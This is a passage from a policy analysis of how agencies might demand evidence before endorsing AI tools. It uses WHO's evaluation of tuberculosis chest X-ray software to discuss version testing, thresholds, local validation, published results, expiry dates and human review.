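| 300 | 0 | none | 280 | 310 |
| 100 | 500 | none | 260 | 310 |
| 100 | 0 | nobody notices the fault in five years | 300 | 310 |
| 300 | 500 | the test catches only half of faults | 180 | 200 |

With these numbers, adopting at once is better than waiting only if the harm is mild, adoption is easy to reverse, and someone is checking for faults. UNDP's evaluators found that most countries could not say how many people used their online services, and a government without that information would be slow to notice a fault.

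The choice is also less stark than in the example, because a ministry needs time to sign contracts and train staff. Even Walia's faster schedule leaves six to twelve months between approval and launch. A test run during those months would delay nothing, and the result would be 400 − 10 = 390, better than either figure for adopting untested. But the government would have to be willing to cancel after spending money on preparations, which is politically difficult.

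A small launch is another option, and it can expose faults that appear only in use. Suppose that the government starts in a tenth of the country and watches closely enough to find any fault within a year. A sound system then yields 10 in the first year and 400 afterwards, while a faulty one costs 30 in harm and 50 to reverse. With 10 for the monitoring, this is worth

0.8 × 410 − 0.2 × 80 − 10 = 302

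That is nearly as good as the perfect test, which in practice does not exist.

All these numbers are invented, including the 20 per cent, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how often such systems have serious faults. The sums also combine gains and losses that fall on different people, so a small convenience for a million people can outweigh a widow's lost pension, even though she did not agree to the trade. They leave out what other countries would learn from one country's test, which strengthens the case for testing. And they assume that the government will wait if the agency does, rather than buy an untested system from a vendor.

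### Software that reads chest X-rays

The World Health Organization waited for evidence before recommending software that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. In 2016 it found too little evidence to support a recommendation. It recommended the software in 2021, after requiring tests on X-rays that the developers could not see or use for training.

WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes three independent evaluations of the same three software products, the only ones with a European CE mark by January 2020. The panel that wrote the recommendation did not know which brand was which. The software gives each X-ray a score, and anyone who scores above a chosen threshold goes on to a laboratory test. The evaluators set each product to catch 90 per cent of people with tuberculosis (its sensitivity) and measured the share of people without the disease that it cleared (its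 specificity).

Sensitivity and specificity both matter because few of the people screened are ill. If 100 people in 10,000 have tuberculosis, software with 90 per cent sensitivity and 70 per cent specificity will flag 90 of them, along with 2,970 people who don't have it. The laboratory must therefore do 3,060 tests to find 90 patients.

Results for both the software and the human readers varied a lot between places, and the two ranges overlapped, so the panel concluded that there was little difference between them. This is fairly weak evidence, because wide ranges can overlap even if one reader is usually better. WHO (2021) rated the certainty of the evidence as low and made the recommendation conditional. The recommendation covered only people aged 15 or over, and other brands qualified only if outside tests showed that they were no worse than the first three. The panel also argued that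 in many clinics the alternative is a doctor without radiology training, who would probably do worse than the readers in the studies.

The evaluations measured accuracy but not whether patients lived longer. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author who works at WHO, still finds limited evidence on survival and cure. This gap matters because finding a patient helps only if treatment follows.

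Clinics kept using the software while WHO waited. The Stop TB Partnership's funding programme began pilots in 2012, and a project in Lusaka, Zambia, started using one product, CAD4TB, in July 2020. Reported tuberculosis cases in the project's areas rose by 254 per cent. The project also brought free tests, portable X-ray machines and publicity, so the software's share of the increase is unknown. Radiologists also read the X-rays, a sensible precaution, particularly since many of the patients were children, for whom WHO still does not recommend the software.

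Accuracy tests on stored X-rays cannot reveal every practical problem. Kumar reports that an early attempt in Zambia to run CAD4TB through the cloud failed because the internet connection had too little bandwidth, and that the team switched to an offline version. He gives no date or location, but doctors in the Lusaka project could consult each other through an online platform, so the problem was probably local. The failure was fairly harmless because staff quickly notice when a connection cannot carry the images, and the team could run the software offline. A trial of a week or two at the clinic would probably have exposed the problem. A badly chosen threshold is more dangerous, since the software keeps producing scores and nobody notices the patients it misses.

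### What has changed since 2021

New versions of the three products soon came out, and competitors appeared. In 2024 WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software for a new evaluation by FIND, a diagnostics non-profit in Geneva. Six products met the standard, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). In the four years between the two decisions, health ministries had little central guidance on whether the version they were buying was as good as the one WHO had reviewed.

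WHO is now adding a check on individual products. *Prequalification of Medical Devices* lists the software as a pilot category for 2026, open only to products that have already passed the policy review. Under the draft requirements, which WHO (2024) published for comment, manufacturers would have to state the exact version and its release date, and justify any evidence from an earlier version. WHO can audit a listed product and remove it. WHO leaves it to health ministries and other national bodies to assess whether the software improves care.

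The evaluation also affects purchases. In July 2026 the Global Drug Facility, the Stop TB Partnership's purchasing arm, began preselecting suppliers that meet its quality requirements, according to i+solutions' *Diagnostics, Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026).

WHO's task was easier than assessing an AI farm adviser or tutor would be, because the software does one task and a laboratory can check the result. Even so, WHO's process shows that an agency can demand evidence, make a qualified recommendation and tighten it later. The World Bank and UNDP could demand evidence from their AI partners in the same way, most likely through the conditions below.

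### Endorsing a tested version and not a brand

Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, tested two versions of one WHO-recommended product on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had tuberculosis. At the old version's threshold, the new version caught 96.4 per cent of cases, compared with 90.4 per cent for the old one, but its specificity was only 23.1 per cent, compared with 45.8. It would have sent 570 more people for laboratory tests and found 17 more patients. That is about 34 extra tests for each extra patient, whereas the old version needed about six tests per patient overall. After the researchers raised the new version's threshold, the two versions performed about equally well.

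The sample included few people with normal X-rays, so the figures would differ in ordinary screening. Even so, a clinic with a fixed supply of tests could run out after an update that the company described as an improvement. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, had already asked authorities to regulate such changes in another product, and *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* recommends evaluating each new version as if it were a new product.

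Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond overall accuracy*, propose a cheaper routine. A programme stays on one version, runs the new one alongside it without acting on the new results, and keeps the ability to switch back. This mainly requires staff time and a stock of X-rays with known laboratory results. If the programme uses a language model hosted in a company's data centre, it also needs the company to keep the old version running. A single small ministry can hardly insist on that, but a development bank negotiating for twenty countries might be able to.

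The testing condition becomes a formality if the supplier decides which updates are too minor to test. WHO's draft leaves some room for this because it lets manufacturers argue that earlier evidence still applies after a change, although WHO judges the argument.

### Tests in local languages and local clinics

Researchers and government testing bodies have already run such tests, including the one on medical advice in Hausa, but no development agency seems to have made one a condition of support. A small test is cheap, though qualified readers may be hard to find for languages with few speakers.

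Thresholds for software that reads X-rays don't transfer well between populations, even though X-rays don't involve language. Chen and colleagues cite a Zambian study in which the software caught 90 per cent of cases among people without HIV and 82 per cent among people with it. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* found that neither of two versions of CAD4TB reached 90 per cent sensitivity with 70 per cent specificity in data from South Africa and Lesotho, although another study had found that the newer version did. The data did not come from typical screening, which may explain the difference. Countries sometimes test a product locally even after WHO has approved it. Zambia's national laboratory began its own validation of a new molecular test that WHO had recommended in March 2026, according to allAfrica's *Why Zambia Is Rethinking Tuberculosis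 Testing, and Why Validation Must Come First*.

A local test can end up fitting a tool to the budget without showing how many patients it misses. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* describes a screening project in Manila that wanted to send no more than 35 per cent of people for laboratory tests. At its first threshold the software flagged 37.5 per cent, so after two weeks the team used data on 88 people to raise the threshold from 25 to 28. The change was reasonable, because the laboratory could not do more tests and the team kept reviewing the results, but the team did not learn how many patients they were missing. In a larger Philippine project that Chen and colleagues describe, a higher threshold raised the estimated share of laboratory tests saved from 24.9 to 41.9 per cent, but also raised the share of cases missed from 4.4 to 10.0 per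 cent.

Language tests could also be superficial. A supplier could translate a list of English questions, test only the official language, and have another AI model mark the answers. Tests are much harder to fake when they use questions that farmers or patients have actually asked, and people who speak their language mark the answers.

### Published results

WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025) includes FIND's performance report as an annex. *Bridging the analog divide*, an evaluation of Genki, one of the products WHO has endorsed, made its full dataset public. By contrast, the joint testing exercise that included Kenya did not name its two models, and Google has published no error rates for its farming network in Uttar Pradesh.

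Publishing costs almost nothing, but suppliers may refuse to take part if their failures will be public. An agency that pays for the product can insist on publication, while a ministry that wants a free pilot has less power to do so.

Published averages can still hide poor results for some groups. In a South African comparison that Chen and colleagues cite, one product correctly cleared 87.3 per cent of healthy people who had never had tuberculosis, but only 37.3 per cent of healthy people who had previously had it. An agency should therefore name the groups likely to fare badly in advance and demand results for each. It also has to keep some test material secret, because developers can train on anything public. WHO's evaluators withheld their test X-rays for this reason.

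### Expiry dates

WHO is trying this with another kind of tuberculosis test. It has told manufacturers that, from the end of 2026, molecular tests it recommended in the past will lose the recommendation unless they have also passed prequalification, and that UN agencies will not be able to buy tests that lose it. WHO has already extended the deadline by a year. Such extensions are the obvious way for an expiry date to become a formality. Clinics come to depend on a product, and when the date arrives, the choice is to extend it or interrupt care. South Africa's highest court faced a similar choice when it let an unlawful payments contract continue.

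Expiry dates also require evaluators who can finish new reviews before old recommendations lapse. WHO asked for X-ray software in 2024 and announced the results in June 2025, so a recommendation that lapsed every year could expire before the next review had finished. In August 2025, WHO (2025) announced a faster process for new tuberculosis tests, in which one team reviews the policy while another reviews the products. It recommended the new class of test seven months later. For an AI model, an endorsement could expire after a fixed period or when the supplier withdraws the version, whichever comes first. Expiry on withdrawal is harder to postpone because the tested product no longer exists.

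### A rehearsed change of supplier

Nobody seems to have required a government to practise replacing its AI supplier. The Zambian team did something similar, without planning to, when it moved from the cloud to an offline version, but it kept the same product. In *Operational feasibility of the ultra-portable digital X-rays with Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, Nigerian programme managers complained that they had to wait for overseas manufacturers to replace faulty parts.

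Rehearsing a switch to a competitor's product would be easy for X-ray software. A programme could run a few thousand stored X-rays through the new product, find the threshold that suits it, and record how long the change took. Rehearsing with a farm-advice tool would require a bank of past questions with marked answers. A welfare system would be the hardest, since staff would also need to be able to pay people by hand for a while.

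The World Bank's procurement guide suggests scoring bidders on their plans for handing over a system, but a plan doesn't show that the handover would work. A rehearsal of the handover may show little more if the current supplier runs it on a few invented records. It is informative if a different company does the work with real data and the ministry's own staff run the service for a day.

### A right to a human decision

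The European Union's data protection law limits decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person, and Kenya's Data Protection Act gives people a similar right. In tuberculosis screening, WHO lets software replace the person who reads the X-ray but requires a further test before treatment. Staff of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Manila took the same view. *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* quotes one of them as saying, "You still have to confirm it with Xpert", a molecular test.

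This protects people whom the software flags by mistake, but not those it wrongly clears, who go home thinking they are well. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that a low score must never delay a test that a patient's symptoms call for. Having a person check the same X-ray would not always help, since expert radiologists saw nothing wrong in 19 of 99 confirmed cases in a rural South African survey that they cite. A useful review brings in new evidence, such as a sputum sample or a visit to a family's home.

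Review also takes staff. If 100,000 households appealed against a welfare formula and each appeal took half an hour, the work would take 50,000 hours, or about a year for 30 officials. If the ministry hired only three, they would have three minutes for each case and would mostly approve what the software decided. An agency could check for this by asking how often reviewers overturn decisions, since a rate near zero means either that the software is rarely wrong or that reviewers aren't properly checking its decisions.

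### Independent evaluators

FIND does not sell the software it evaluates, and it tests every product on the same X-rays, mostly from low- and middle-income countries. That is a better arrangement than in the Nairobi clinic study, which OpenAI helped to run. However, WHO's policy statement lists a member from FIND on the advisory group that judged the results. This is a small conflict of interest, because FIND gains little if one product beats another.

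Independent evaluation is expensive to set up because someone has to collect thousands of cases with known answers and keep them secret, but the cost per country falls as more countries use the results. An agency is better placed to pay for this than any single ministry. Independent evaluation can still become a formality if the evaluator needs the supplier's permission to publish or hopes for the next contract.

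The lender may have the more serious conflict of interest. WHO does not lend governments money to buy X-ray software, so it loses little by rejecting a product. World Bank staff who have spent two years preparing a project would lose it if the evaluator found a serious fault. Privacy International's complaint that the Bank both funds ID systems and judges them would apply equally to AI, unless the loan agreement let someone outside the project stop payment.
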